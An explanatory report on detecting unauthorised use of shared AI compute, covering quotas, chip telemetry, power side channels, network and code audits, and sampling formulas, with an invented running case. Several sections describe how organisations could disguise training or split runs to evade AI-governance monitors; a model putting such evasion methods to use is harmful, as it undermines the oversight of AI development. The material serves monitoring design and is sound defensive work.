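# Detecting and deterring unauthorised use of shared AI compute when monitoring is imperfect

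## Shared AI compute, its limits and how they are broken

Shared AI compute is a stock of AI chips that several organisations use under an allocation, a subsidy scheme or a rental contract. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once and which developers need to train and run AI models. Usage is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour. Each organisation has an authorised limit, which may cap its total computing or the size of a single job, or restrict who may use the chips and for what purpose. The compute provider runs the chips and gives others access. The monitor checks compliance, and may be the provider, a funder, a regulator or an outside auditor. Because the monitor sees only part of what happens on the chips, it misses some breaches and suspects some honest users.

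### Why organisations share chips

Cost is the main reason organisations share AI compute. Outlook Respawn (2026) describes a growing Indian market in rented GPUs among businesses that want flexible access without buying and operating the hardware. A company that trains a model for six weeks can return rented chips afterwards, while an owner keeps paying for them. Governments also want to widen access to compute. In a February 2026 document, PIB, the Indian government's press office, noted that scarce computing power had confined AI development to a few large institutions, and presented subsidised, shared chips as the remedy.

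One form of shared compute is the public cluster, in which a public body buys the machines and grants time on them. The largest European example is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a partnership of the European Union, participating states and private members. By April 2026, it had procured 12 supercomputers and was overseeing 19 "AI Factories", centres that offer computing and support to companies and researchers (EuroHPC JU, 2026). According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, the EU's share of these machines' capacity is between 35% and 50%. The host countries allocate the rest, so two users of the same chips may answer to different bodies under different terms.

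In a subsidised national pool, the government can fund access to compute without owning the hardware. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private companies supply the chips and the state pays part of the bill for approved users. Ordinary cloud rental is an unsubsidised contract between a customer and a provider. These forms are starting to overlap. In July 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) announced that it and several states would buy computing time from a planned class of larger facilities, the AI Gigafactories, for public and private users.

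### Four kinds of limit

The simplest limit is on quantity. EuroHPC JU sorts industrial applicants to its AI Factories into tracks by how much compute they request. Newcomers can get a small allocation within two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). The middle track offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours on a single system for at most three months, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. That is roughly 23 GPUs running continuously for three months. Anyone who needs more applies to the Large Scale track, which lasts up to a year, as EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* explains. India also sorts requests by size, automatically approving those below 5,000 GPU-hours each month and sending larger ones to a committee, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India*.

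Some limits restrict what the computing may be used for. IUSS Pavia, an Italian university school, lets users of its cluster do commercial work only up to 20% of "total activity", and they must consult the school's office first. The English version of the rules doesn't make clear whether the 20% applies to each user or to the whole cluster, which matters to anyone who has to check it. A similar limit in EU law is clearer. The 2021 regulation on the EuroHPC JU, in its original text on EUR-Lex, capped commercial services at 20% of the EU's access time on each supercomputer. That cap binds the body that allocates the time, and an individual customer could not breach it alone. Project terms can be stricter. *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026) requires all work on a EuroHPC supercomputer in Sofia to match the approved proposal or contract. Users need written permission before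 any material departure, and they may not mine cryptocurrency or run unrelated jobs.

A third kind of limit is on who may use the compute. Some rules restrict which organisations may apply. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* require applicants to its scientific track to have their seat in an EU member state or an associated country. The Indian portal admits recognised startups with AI experience, smaller businesses, government bodies, and researchers whose publications meet a citation threshold. Other rules restrict who may use an account once an organisation has access. IUSS Pavia makes accounts personal and non-transferable, and Kolev forbids users to resell or sublicense access. Export rules on remote access can also restrict use by country.

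The fourth limit would cap the scale of a single training run, the continuous computation that produces a model. Real examples are hard to find. EuroHPC JU defines its tracks by total GPU-hours, and Kolev's policy has no ceiling on one run. The closest example is a cap on duration. A consultant interviewed for *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) complained that a seven-day limit on leases of IndiaAI chips put longer jobs at risk. But a cap on days is a weak proxy for a cap on scale, because a thousand chips can do 168,000 GPU-hours of work in a week and ten chips only 1,680. A total allocation does not control how large each run is either, since an organisation can spend a million GPU-hours on one very large model or on thousands of small experiments. That difference would matter to a regulator worried about the capabilities of the largest models, but not to a funder worried only about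 the bill.

### Why a low price tempts users

IndiaAI shows how a subsidy creates a reason to break the rules. In June 2026, Singh reported a headline rate of about ₹65 per GPU-hour, and Outlook Respawn gives a range of ₹65 to ₹92 ($0.67 to $0.95). Two discounts produce this rate. Suppliers first compete to offer the lowest price. By October 2026 the average winning bid was about ₹115, and about ₹140 for Nvidia's H100, a high-end chip, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government then pays up to 40% of the cost for eligible users, and the full 40% would reduce ₹115 to ₹69, close to the headline rate.

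Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* reports that India's union minister Ashwini Vaishnaw has put the world market rate at $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. At that rate, an approved user pays between a quarter and two-fifths of the market price, and each hour diverted to other work is worth between $1.50 and $2.30. Diverting the whole of the largest allocation that qualifies for automatic approval, a little under 5,000 GPU-hours, would be worth around $10,000. That is hardly enough to motivate fraud, but the gain rises in proportion to the size of the allocation.

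The comparison is rough, because prices vary by chip and over time. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026) lists a machine with eight A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, at about ₹3,176 an hour in March 2026, or nearly ₹400 (about $4) per chip. Even with 40% off, a user would gain little or nothing by diverting it. The incentive to divert compute depends on the gap between the discounted and market prices of the particular chip, so a monitor who relied on the headline rate would misjudge it.

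The pool is large and still growing. PIB counted more than 38,000 GPUs in February 2026. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) reports that more than 45,000 had joined by June and that 237 projects had used the subsidised computing by August. But Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy think tank, found only 15,114 GPUs in use when the portal offered around 40,000. Officials told Business Standard in October that the government would probably encourage suppliers to sell capacity to anyone in the world at commercial rates until Indian demand picked up. Suppliers could not sell it at the bid prices, the officials said, because the state subsidises those. If the plan goes ahead, the same companies will sell the same kinds of chip at two prices, and a subsidised user who secretly served commercial customers would keep the difference.

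In Europe, the discount can equal the full commercial price. Small AI companies pay nothing for industrial access to the AI Factories, while other industrial users can buy time commercially, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*.

### Misuse, theft and honest overruns

For deterrence, misuse means an organisation with legitimate access using shared compute beyond its authorised limit. It excludes theft, such as the 2026 cases described in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, in which criminals broke into corporate cloud accounts to run AI models and left some victims with bills of up to $1 million. A provider needs better access controls to stop intruders, but an approved user already has access. A monitor has some leverage over approved users because they have a contract, a reputation and future applications to lose.

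An organisation can also cross a limit without deciding to. A faulty script may keep submitting jobs over a weekend, or a research project may drift from its proposal through a series of reasonable steps. These honest overruns can look just like misuse in the usage logs, which rarely show what the organisation knew or intended. The distinction matters because penalties deter misuse by influencing the decision to break the rules. Honest overruns involve no such decision, though penalties can still make people more careful about accidents.

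Providers do not all define misuse in the same way. Kolev includes significant under-use of an allocation without justification. This rule makes sense because hours that one project hoards are unavailable to others. But it also gives a company that has asked for too much another reason to fill its spare hours with something else. The hours are already cheap, and now leaving them empty may count against the company.

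### What a quota can enforce and what needs monitoring

A provider can often enforce a quantity limit without monitoring users. Large clusters run a scheduler, software that queues jobs and assigns them to chips. The scheduler can subtract each job's GPU-hours from the project's balance and reject new jobs when the balance reaches zero. A user cannot exceed this kind of limit, called a hard quota, just by choosing to. Discoverer uses a common scheduler called SLURM, and Kolev notes that every user of the cluster can see each project's limit and consumption. The 2021 EuroHPC regulation also requires the centres that host the machines to have a certified audit procedure for users' access time.

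Quotas still have gaps. A user can charge work to another project's account, which Kolev expressly forbids, or several related companies can each apply for a separate allocation. Limits on the size of a training run can be evaded in similar ways. The scheduler can cap the number of chips per job, but a developer may split a run into smaller jobs or spread it over several providers, and detecting this requires someone to notice that the pieces belong together.

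Limits on purpose are harder to check, because an hour of approved research and an hour of unapproved commercial work use up the balance at the same rate. Telling them apart requires information about the work itself. Telemetry, the routine measurements of a running chip such as power draw and memory use, can give hints without revealing code or data, but power draw does not identify a customer. Providers also have good reasons not to look further. Discoverer's operators monitor logs and network traffic as far as operations, security and accounting require, and do not routinely inspect the content of users' datasets. Limits on end users are hard to check for the same reason, because one properly registered account can be used to run a service with thousands of customers whom the provider never sees.

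In November 2026, critics in India asked whether public support was paying for a commercial service launched by Sarvam AI, a startup that had trained models on subsidised IndiaAI chips. The service offered Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Asianet Newsable's *Govt Finds No Misuse of IndiaAI Mission Support Given to Sarvam AI* reports the reply of Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar, who said the company had used the subsidised chips to train its own model and ran the service on GPUs it had obtained privately. S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, found no misuse.

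Nothing in the reporting contradicts Sarvam's account. NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI* quotes the basis for the finding as "what Sarvam has told us", together with "the experience that people have had". A total of GPU-hours could not have settled the matter, because it would not show which chips did which work. The question may come up again, because Krishnan said that the scheme had so far supported only training, while the consultant in Singh's article estimated that more than 60% of startups asking for access wanted chips for inference (running finished models). The government is working on support for inference, which would permit some uses that now breach the rules.

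### The four outcomes of monitoring

Monitoring of this kind is probabilistic. The organisation may or may not comply, and the monitor may or may not raise a signal, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The monitor raises a signal | The monitor raises no signal |
|---|---|---|
| **The organisation misuses compute** | Misuse caught | Misuse missed |
| **The organisation complies** | Compliance wrongly flagged (a false alarm) | Compliance cleared |

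The detection probability, p, is the overall chance that the monitor finds misuse in a given year. It determines the top row, so if p is 30%, the monitor misses 70% of misuse. The false alarm rate determines the bottom row, and p alone does not determine that rate. A monitor that flagged every organisation would catch all misuse but also accuse every innocent user, while one that flagged nobody would make no false accusations but miss all misuse. Practical systems lie in between. For a given set of evidence, requiring less of it before raising a flag usually produces both more correct flags and more false alarms.

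The two errors harm different people. When the monitor misses misuse, the funder pays for work it did not approve, and on a full cluster other projects wait longer. After a false alarm, an honest organisation has to explain itself, perhaps with its jobs on hold. The right-hand column also shows why compliance statistics can mislead. A year without signals may mean that everyone complied, or that misuse was common and p was low.

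### A running case

The following case is invented, and its numbers recur throughout. A company has permission to use 1,000,000 GPU-hours a year on shared AI compute for one named project. It pays a subsidised $1 per GPU-hour, against a market price of $3. The allocation equals about 114 GPUs running continuously, and if the company uses all its hours, the subsidy is worth $2 million a year.

The company considers putting 200,000 of those hours to commercial work that nobody has approved. On the open market the same computing would cost $600,000. Through the allocation it costs $200,000. The gain from misuse, written G, is the difference:

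G = 200,000 × ($3 − $1) = $400,000 a year.

This figure assumes that the named project can spare the hours. If it needed all of them, the company would have to buy replacements at $3 an hour and the gain would disappear. The figure also assumes that the commercial work is worth at least $3 an hour to the company; otherwise, the saving overstates what the company gains.

The breach lies in what the compute was used for. Total consumption stays at 1,000,000 GPU-hours, so a hard quota never stops a job, and the accounts show only that the project used its full allocation. The 200,000 hours are misuse under this company's terms, though they would be legitimate under a rule that allowed commercial work up to 20% of each user's activity. To detect the misuse, the monitor has to find out what roughly 23 of the 114 chips were doing.

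## How likely monitoring is to detect misuse

The detection probability, p, depends on the limit in question and the evidence available, so the same monitor can be almost certain to catch one kind of breach and have no chance of catching another. In the running case, a hard quota caps the company's total hours but cannot reveal that some were diverted. Better evidence usually means looking more closely at a customer's affairs. The table lists the main sources of evidence, starting with the least intrusive.

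| Evidence | What it can test | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Usage and billing records | Quantity, and the size and length of jobs | What the work was for |
| Customer identity | Who holds the account | Whom the account holder is working for |
| Chip telemetry | The type of work, such as training or inference | Which project the work belongs to |
| Electrical current and power | The type of work and, very roughly, the amount | Which project the work belongs to |
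| Network traffic | Outside users, and links between jobs | Work whose results stay inside |
| Code and logs | Purpose | Unlogged work, and who is paying |

### Usage records and customer identity

Providers already hold the evidence that is easiest to get. According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), cloud companies know what hardware each customer reserved and for how long. To maintain their equipment, they also collect data on energy use and network traffic, and some record how busy each chip is. They do not collect customers' code, data or training settings, because that would violate customers' privacy.

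These records are enough to enforce a limit on quantity. They also help enforce a limit on scale, because large training runs stand out by using thousands of chips for many days. But Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider job size a poor signal for checking whether a state is keeping to a treaty. A data centre under such a treaty has in effect one customer, who can split a large job into pieces that look harmless. A commercial provider is better placed because it can add up all the jobs under one account, so a customer has to spread the work over several accounts or providers to hide the total.

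Identity checks test whether a user is authorised to use the chips. Providers record names, billing addresses, payment cards, IP addresses and device identifiers, which can show, for instance, that someone is logging in to a university's account from a company's network. These checks are much less useful against an account holder who secretly works for others.

### Linking records across providers

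Seferis and Fist propose combining usage and identity records to detect "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a training run so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Their example is the threshold of 10^26 operations in a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025.

Seferis and Fist's procedure begins with individual jobs. The provider measures a job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between the machines it uses. If all three exceed set thresholds, or if the customer has declared the job as training, the provider classes it as training. If only one or two do, the provider classes it as "potentially training", and if none does, the provider clears it. For total operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 at this stage, a hundredth of the legal threshold, because a training run can be split into smaller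 jobs.

The next step is to add up one customer's suspect jobs across all providers. Jobs that ran one after another count together, because a developer can save a half-trained model and continue elsewhere. Jobs that ran at the same time count together if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, because the parts of a training run normally have to keep sharing updates. An inspection follows if the total passes the legal threshold, or if the jobs' combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model in less than about three or four years.

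The scheme rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run training at the frontier.
- Providers can record the necessary measurements without breaching customers' privacy.
- Providers can verify who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months, so forcing them to go much more slowly is enough.

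The reporting assumption is the weakest. Providers only partly report such jobs today, and their willingness to report more depends on their motives as well as on technology. Seferis and Fist argue for the procedure but did not test it on real records, and they report no error rates. They acknowledge that it would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a large model with almost no exchange of data. It would also miss two subsidiaries with separate customer identifiers unless somebody recorded their common ownership.

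The scheme would not help in the running case. An Nvidia A100 chip has a published peak of 312 trillion operations a second in a common number format, so 200,000 hours on such chips amount to at most 2.2 × 10^23 operations, less than 1/400 of the legal threshold. A funder could still use linked records for the simpler purpose of finding companies that hold several allocations for the same project.

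### Chip telemetry

Telemetry is the least intrusive evidence about the work itself. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) studied how well it distinguishes training from other work. They read nine signals once a second from Nvidia chips: processor activity, memory activity, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and from the host computer, measured separately in each direction. Their 1,404 runs on nine GPU models included 867 of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

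Rahman and Tajdari calculated 166 statistics for each 30-second window of readings, including the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. They fed these to a random forest, a classifier in which decision trees (400 in this case) vote on the answer, and tested it on runs it had not learned from. It was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work as training. Training shows up clearly in the readings because the chip has to calculate both the model's outputs and how to adjust the model, which together take about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

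Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for unfamiliar disguises that the researchers built knowing how the classifier worked. The researchers also ran their tests only on single machines with up to eight Nvidia chips, so the results may not carry over to a run that spans hundreds of machines.

A false-positive rate of 3.06% can produce many false alarms because it applies to every window. The 114 chips in the running case would produce 13,680 windows an hour, and if all the chips were running permitted inference, the classifier would wrongly flag about 420 of those windows. A monitor could react only to persistent flags, but a legitimate job that resembles training may trigger flags all day. The threshold is adjustable, and Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms than a provider with paying customers would.

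The readings also have to be genuine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with privileged control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. This is a serious problem when a government is checking the owner of a data centre, the situation most of this research addresses. On shared compute, the provider normally controls the host, so the customer cannot alter the counters. The problem returns if a customer rents whole machines and installs its own system software, or if a funder does not trust the provider. Monfared and colleagues propose sending the chip computing puzzles and timing its answers, since a chip that is busy with something else responds more slowly. This can show that a chip is busy but not whether the work is allowed.

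A classifier that recognises training cannot by itself show whether the training is authorised. Suppose the company's approved project is training a medical model, but it diverts hours to training a sales model for a client. A perfect classifier would label both as training, and p would be zero. The 98.9% figure is the chance of recognising training, so it is relevant to misuse only if the rule restricts the type of work. When IndiaAI supported only training, for example, telemetry could in principle have shown whether Sarvam was running its commercial service on its subsidised chips. Even under such a rule, a monitor would have to allow for some legitimate inference, since developers run their models to test them.

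### Electrical current and power

Readings from a sensor outside the chip are harder to forge, but somebody has to install and protect the sensor. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. This is about as accurate as telemetry and, like telemetry, identifies only the type of workload.

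Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method closer to what a monitor of shared compute needs. Kimpson recorded the current a chip drew during its declared work (inference and idling) and flagged anything that looked different, without needing examples of forbidden work. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. Over a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds.

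It also raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip ran inference for only about half an hour of that time and was otherwise idle. It raised no false alarms during inference, but so short a test cannot rule out a rate of up to about six an hour.

An alarm from this system shows that work is undeclared, but not whether it is training. That suits a rule that ties compute to a named project, but it makes the monitor's accuracy depend on the reference recording of permitted work. With a reference made in a single session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. Other faults were harder to notice. With one kind of incomplete reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes it should have flagged. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so its output looked the same as that of a working monitor with an honest user. Kimpson recommends testing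 the monitor regularly with work that it ought to flag.

The experiment used one small model on one chip. A research team that changes its methods every week would constantly need new recordings. Kimpson also did not test whether the check can tell one project's training from another's, which is the hard version of the running case.

A single meter on a building's power supply is less intrusive than a probe on every chip but gives coarser evidence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting training from the building's power draw. Chips in a training run alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, so the power draw rises and falls in a rhythm, which the method tracks even as it speeds up or slows down. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five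 minutes of readings. Over a day, it detected at least 87% of the best-hidden runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

Those figures come from simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. The simulation also made detection easier than it is likely to be on a shared cluster, because one main job accounted for 90% of the computing power behind the meter. The 23 or so diverted chips in the running case would contribute far less to the total, and the approved project might produce a similar rhythm anyway.

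Monitoring can reduce misuse even when it fails to detect it, because disguising the work takes extra compute. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well. At the lower figure, the 200,000 hours used by the company in the running case would do the work of about 104,000 undisguised hours, worth $311,000 on the open market. The company pays $200,000 for its hours, so its gain would fall from $400,000 to about $111,000. At the upper figure, the work would be worth only $163,000, and the company would lose money.

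### How much work a power reading can hide

Power can also serve as a check on the amount of computing, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could be done without making the energy total look suspicious. The same total can fit very different amounts of computing because some operations use much more energy than others. On Nvidia A100 chips, the energy per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of differences in number format, and it still varied twofold within a single format.

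Let h be the share of a machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. Let β be the most hidden work that the reading cannot rule out, as a multiple of that capacity. With the measured values, rounded, and a monitor who can check the number format of the declared work, the upper bound is

β = min[2.14h + 0.26, 2(1 − h)].

The first expression is the limit set by energy. It rises with h because more declared work leaves more doubt about how much energy that work should have used. The second is the limit set by time, since hidden work must fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The factor of 2 allows for hidden work in a format that runs twice as fast. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where β is 1.16, so in the worst case the meter cannot rule out hidden work that exceeds the machine's declared capacity.

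That worst case may not be achievable in practice, but Kimpson and colleagues did hide work equal to 0.41 of capacity in real runs. The bound drops to 0.059 only if several extra conditions all hold. For example, the monitor must re-run the declared work on its own machines and know the clock speed at which the customer's chips ran. No reliable method of reading that speed is in use yet.

The calculation has a more basic weakness when the limit is on what the compute may be used for, because it assumes the declared work took place. The company in the running case declares 1,000,000 hours of project work but does only 800,000. Its commercial work replaces project work rather than adding to it, so there may be no excess energy to find. A power total is better suited to checking whether someone ran more computing than they declared.

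### Network traffic, code and logs

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all the traffic into and out of a data centre. The monitor receives only hashes, short codes that can confirm what the data were without revealing them. The device would make the results of hidden work harder to smuggle out, though it would not directly prevent the work. On shared compute, traffic records are most useful for enforcing limits on end users, because a commercial service exchanges messages with outsiders all day. They are less useful against a company that trains a model for a client and sends out one file at the end.

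Traffic between the chips is more revealing and more intrusive. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that it could provide important information about the overall computation when a job runs on many chips. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about traffic within a server, because training and inference both benefit from dividing work among chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose recording a random sample of the traffic and checking whether it fits the work the customer declared. They list the required analysis as an open research problem.

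Code, data and job logs are the most direct evidence of what compute is being used for. An auditor can compare a training script and its dataset with the approved proposal, which could distinguish a medical model from a sales model when telemetry could not. But these records are a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues describe ways to check the work without exposing them. Chips could sign certificates recording which code and data produced a model, or trusted machines could re-run random segments of the work to see whether the results match. Confidential computing, a security feature already present in some chips, lets two parties run an agreed test on encrypted material and learn only the result.

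Auditors cannot yet rely heavily on these methods. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chipmakers, sometimes on small budgets. Even a complete set of files would not always show whether a script served the approved project or a paying client, so an auditor may also need contracts, invoices and interviews with staff. The audit accuracy, d, is therefore below 100% even when the company opens its files.

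### Combining several checks

None of these experiments measured the chance of catching an approved user who diverts hours from one project to another, so the probabilities that follow are invented. Suppose that the monitor audits a quarter of organisations each year (q = 0.25) and that an audit finds the diverted work four times out of five (d = 0.8). Audits alone then give a detection probability of p1 = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. Suppose also that a review of network traffic has a probability of p2 = 0.30 of finding the same misuse. The company escapes only if both checks miss it. If the checks are independent, the overall probability is

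p = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) = 1 − 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.44.

Independence means that a miss by one check does not make a miss by the other more likely. This often fails in practice, because two checks that both rely on the company's own description of its work tend to miss the same cases. Adding the audits leaves p at 0.30 if the traffic review would catch everything the audits catch, and raises it to 0.50 if the two checks never catch the same case. The formula's 0.44 lies between these values, and a monitor who does not know how the checks overlap should quote the range.

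False alarms accumulate in the same way. If audits wrongly flag 1% of honest organisations in a year and the traffic review wrongly flags 5%, about 6% are wrongly flagged at least once. The monitor could act only when both checks flag an organisation, which would cut that figure to 0.05%, but p would fall to 0.06. How far to trust an alarm depends on these rates and on how common misuse is.

Repeated readings by one instrument are the least independent. In the simulations of a building's power supply, the strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. A day contains 288 such windows, and if each were an independent chance of detection, the probability of escaping all of them would be practically zero. Yet 13% of those runs escaped for the whole day. The comparison is loose because the daily test allowed fewer false alarms, but it suggests that multiplying the probabilities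 for single windows would understate the chance of escape, since an instrument that misses a disguised job once is likely to miss the same job under the same disguise again.

### The least-watched route

The formula for combining checks applies when they all cover the same act. Organisations often have a choice of acts. The company in the running case could divert hours from its own allocation, charge the commercial work to another project's account, or have a related company apply for a separate allocation elsewhere. Suppose that the detection probabilities for these routes are 44%, 20% and 5%. A company that knows this and wants to avoid being caught will use the related company, so the effective p is

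p = min(0.44, 0.20, 0.05) = 0.05.

Baker and colleagues say that, under an international agreement, the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting it by the least-watched route. They propose six layers of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Layers that cover the same route reinforce each other, but they don't help detect violations by a route that none of them covers. In the example, the monitor could double the audit rate for the company's own allocation without changing the effective p. Linking ownership records would triple the effective p if it raised the chance of finding the related company's application from 5% to 15%.

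The rule is an approximation, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. The company might accept a greater risk on a cheaper route, because a poorly watched one can be expensive (setting up a related company with a plausible project, for example, takes time and money). It might also divide the work between routes. If it used all three, and the probabilities stayed the same and were independent, its chance of being caught at least once would be 1 − 0.56 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 57%. But smaller diversions are often harder to notice, so dividing the work could lower the risk on each route.

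## How many audits to run and whom to audit

An auditor rarely examines everything an organisation has run. In a typical audit of shared compute, the auditor would pick some jobs, ask for the code, data and contracts behind them, and judge whether each job belonged to the approved project. The audit's accuracy, d, therefore depends on how many jobs the auditor examines and how well the auditor judges each one.

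### How many jobs to examine

Let f be the share of an organisation's jobs that are misuse, and let a be the chance that an auditor who examines a misused job recognises it as misuse. A job drawn at random exposes misuse with probability fa, and fails to do so with probability 1 − fa. If the auditor draws m jobs independently, the chance that none of them exposes misuse is (1 − fa)^m. The chance of finding misuse is therefore

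d = 1 − (1 − fa)^m.

In the running case, the company diverts a fifth of its GPU-hours, so f = 0.2 if its jobs are all about the same size. With a = 0.8 and ten jobs, d = 1 − 0.84^10, or about 83%. The value of a is invented, so the rest of the running case uses a rounded audit accuracy of d = 0.8.

Rare misuse is much harder to find. If f is 0.01, the same audit finds misuse only about 8% of the time, and the auditor would need to examine 201 jobs to find it 80% of the time. A larger sample also produces more false alarms. An auditor who mistakes one honest job in a thousand for misuse will wrongly flag about 1% of honest organisations after examining ten jobs each, but about 18% after examining 201.

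The company can make its misuse rare in this sense without giving up any of the gain, because f is a share of jobs, not of hours. Suppose it runs 1,000 jobs a year and puts all 200,000 diverted hours into ten large ones. Then f is 0.01, and an audit of ten random jobs will probably miss them. The auditor can instead make a job's chance of selection proportional to its GPU-hours, which brings the expected share of misuse among the selected jobs back to 0.2.

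Weighting by size does not help when the evidence of cheating is confined to a few moments. Baker and colleagues give the example of a verifier who checks a declared training run by re-running random parts of it. A developer could splice together segments of different runs and present them as one. Only the splices would look wrong, and a random sample would probably miss them, so Baker and colleagues recommend additional rules that a spliced record could not satisfy.

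*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested the sampling formula on real training runs. The verifier re-ran k randomly chosen segments of a run and compared the results with the developer's saved records. If a share s of the segments was fabricated, the formula predicted a detection rate of at least 1 − (1 − s)^k, and the measured rates roughly agreed. The models had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Re-running a segment also shows only whether the training took place as described, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often an auditor would recognise work done for the wrong customer.

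The formula holds only if the organisation cannot predict which jobs the auditor will pick. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an attacker who tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation and a client who checks ten, which gives about a 65% chance of detection. If the attacker knew which ten, the chance would be zero. Nguyen and colleagues prevent this by selecting the segments with a random number generated only after the developer has committed to the records. An auditor of shared compute could similarly have the provider lock the year's job records before anyone draws the sample.

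The formula also assumes that each draw is independent of the others, which is never quite true. Auditors do not examine the same job twice, which slightly raises their chance of finding misuse. If the company ran only 20 jobs, four of them misuse, an audit of ten different jobs would find misuse about 89% of the time instead of 83%. A shared cover story can lower d by more than this. If the company describes all its commercial jobs in the same plausible way, an auditor who accepts the story once may accept it every time. In the extreme case, the auditor either sees through the story for every job (80%) or accepts it for every job. If the draws are otherwise independent, the ten-job audit has an 89% chance of including at least one misused job, so d falls to about 71%. Auditing more jobs cannot raise d above 80%.

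### Repeated audits

With an audit rate of q = 0.25 and an audit accuracy of d = 0.8, audits find the company's misuse with probability 0.2 in any one year. If the misuse continues and the years are independent, the chance that the monitor has found it after n years is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 49% after three years, 67% after five and 89% after ten.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of accumulation to check whether a cloud service ran the AI model it promised. Each check opens only a few randomly chosen entries in the record of a computation, so it gives less assurance than a full cryptographic proof but takes much less computation. A service that answers many queries is checked many times.

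Repeating audits helps much less if they all have the same blind spot. Suppose d is 0.8 because one company in five has a cover story that always fools the auditor. A second audit would then add nothing, whereas two independent audits would find misuse 96% of the time. Over ten years at the same audit rate, the chance of detection would be about 75% instead of 89%, and it would never exceed 80%. To do better, the monitor has to check different evidence, such as invoices after a year of checking code. A new auditor may also notice what the last one missed, but someone unfamiliar with the company may miss other things at first.

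### Sampling chips to find a large training run

A monitor can use the same reasoning to decide how many chips to inspect. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a system for enforcing rules on large training runs, including against governments that own their chips. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, and inspectors would visit a random sample of chips. The owner would have to account for every snapshot with records of the training that produced it. Inspecting a single chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run would expose the run.

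Shavit calculates s, the number of chips to inspect in each round:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − x)] × (T_m ÷ T), where x = (H ÷ rTC) × (1 − e^(−wT_m)).

(Shavit writes a for r and f for w.) The terms are as follows:

- H is the size of training run, in operations, above which the rule applies.
- r is the number of operations a chip can perform in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. H ÷ rT is then the smallest number of chips that could do the work in time.
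- C is the number of chips the owner has. Dividing by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run.
- w is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day, and T_m is the number of days between rounds of inspection. Because the snapshots come at random times, 1 − e^(−wT_m) is the chance that a chip has saved at least one during that period.
- p is the probability with which the monitor wants to catch the run.
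- T_m ÷ T spreads the inspections over the rounds that take place while the run lasts.

The quantity x is the chance that one inspected chip holds evidence, and corresponds to fa in an audit of jobs. Solving 1 − (1 − x)^s = p for s gives the part of the formula in square brackets.

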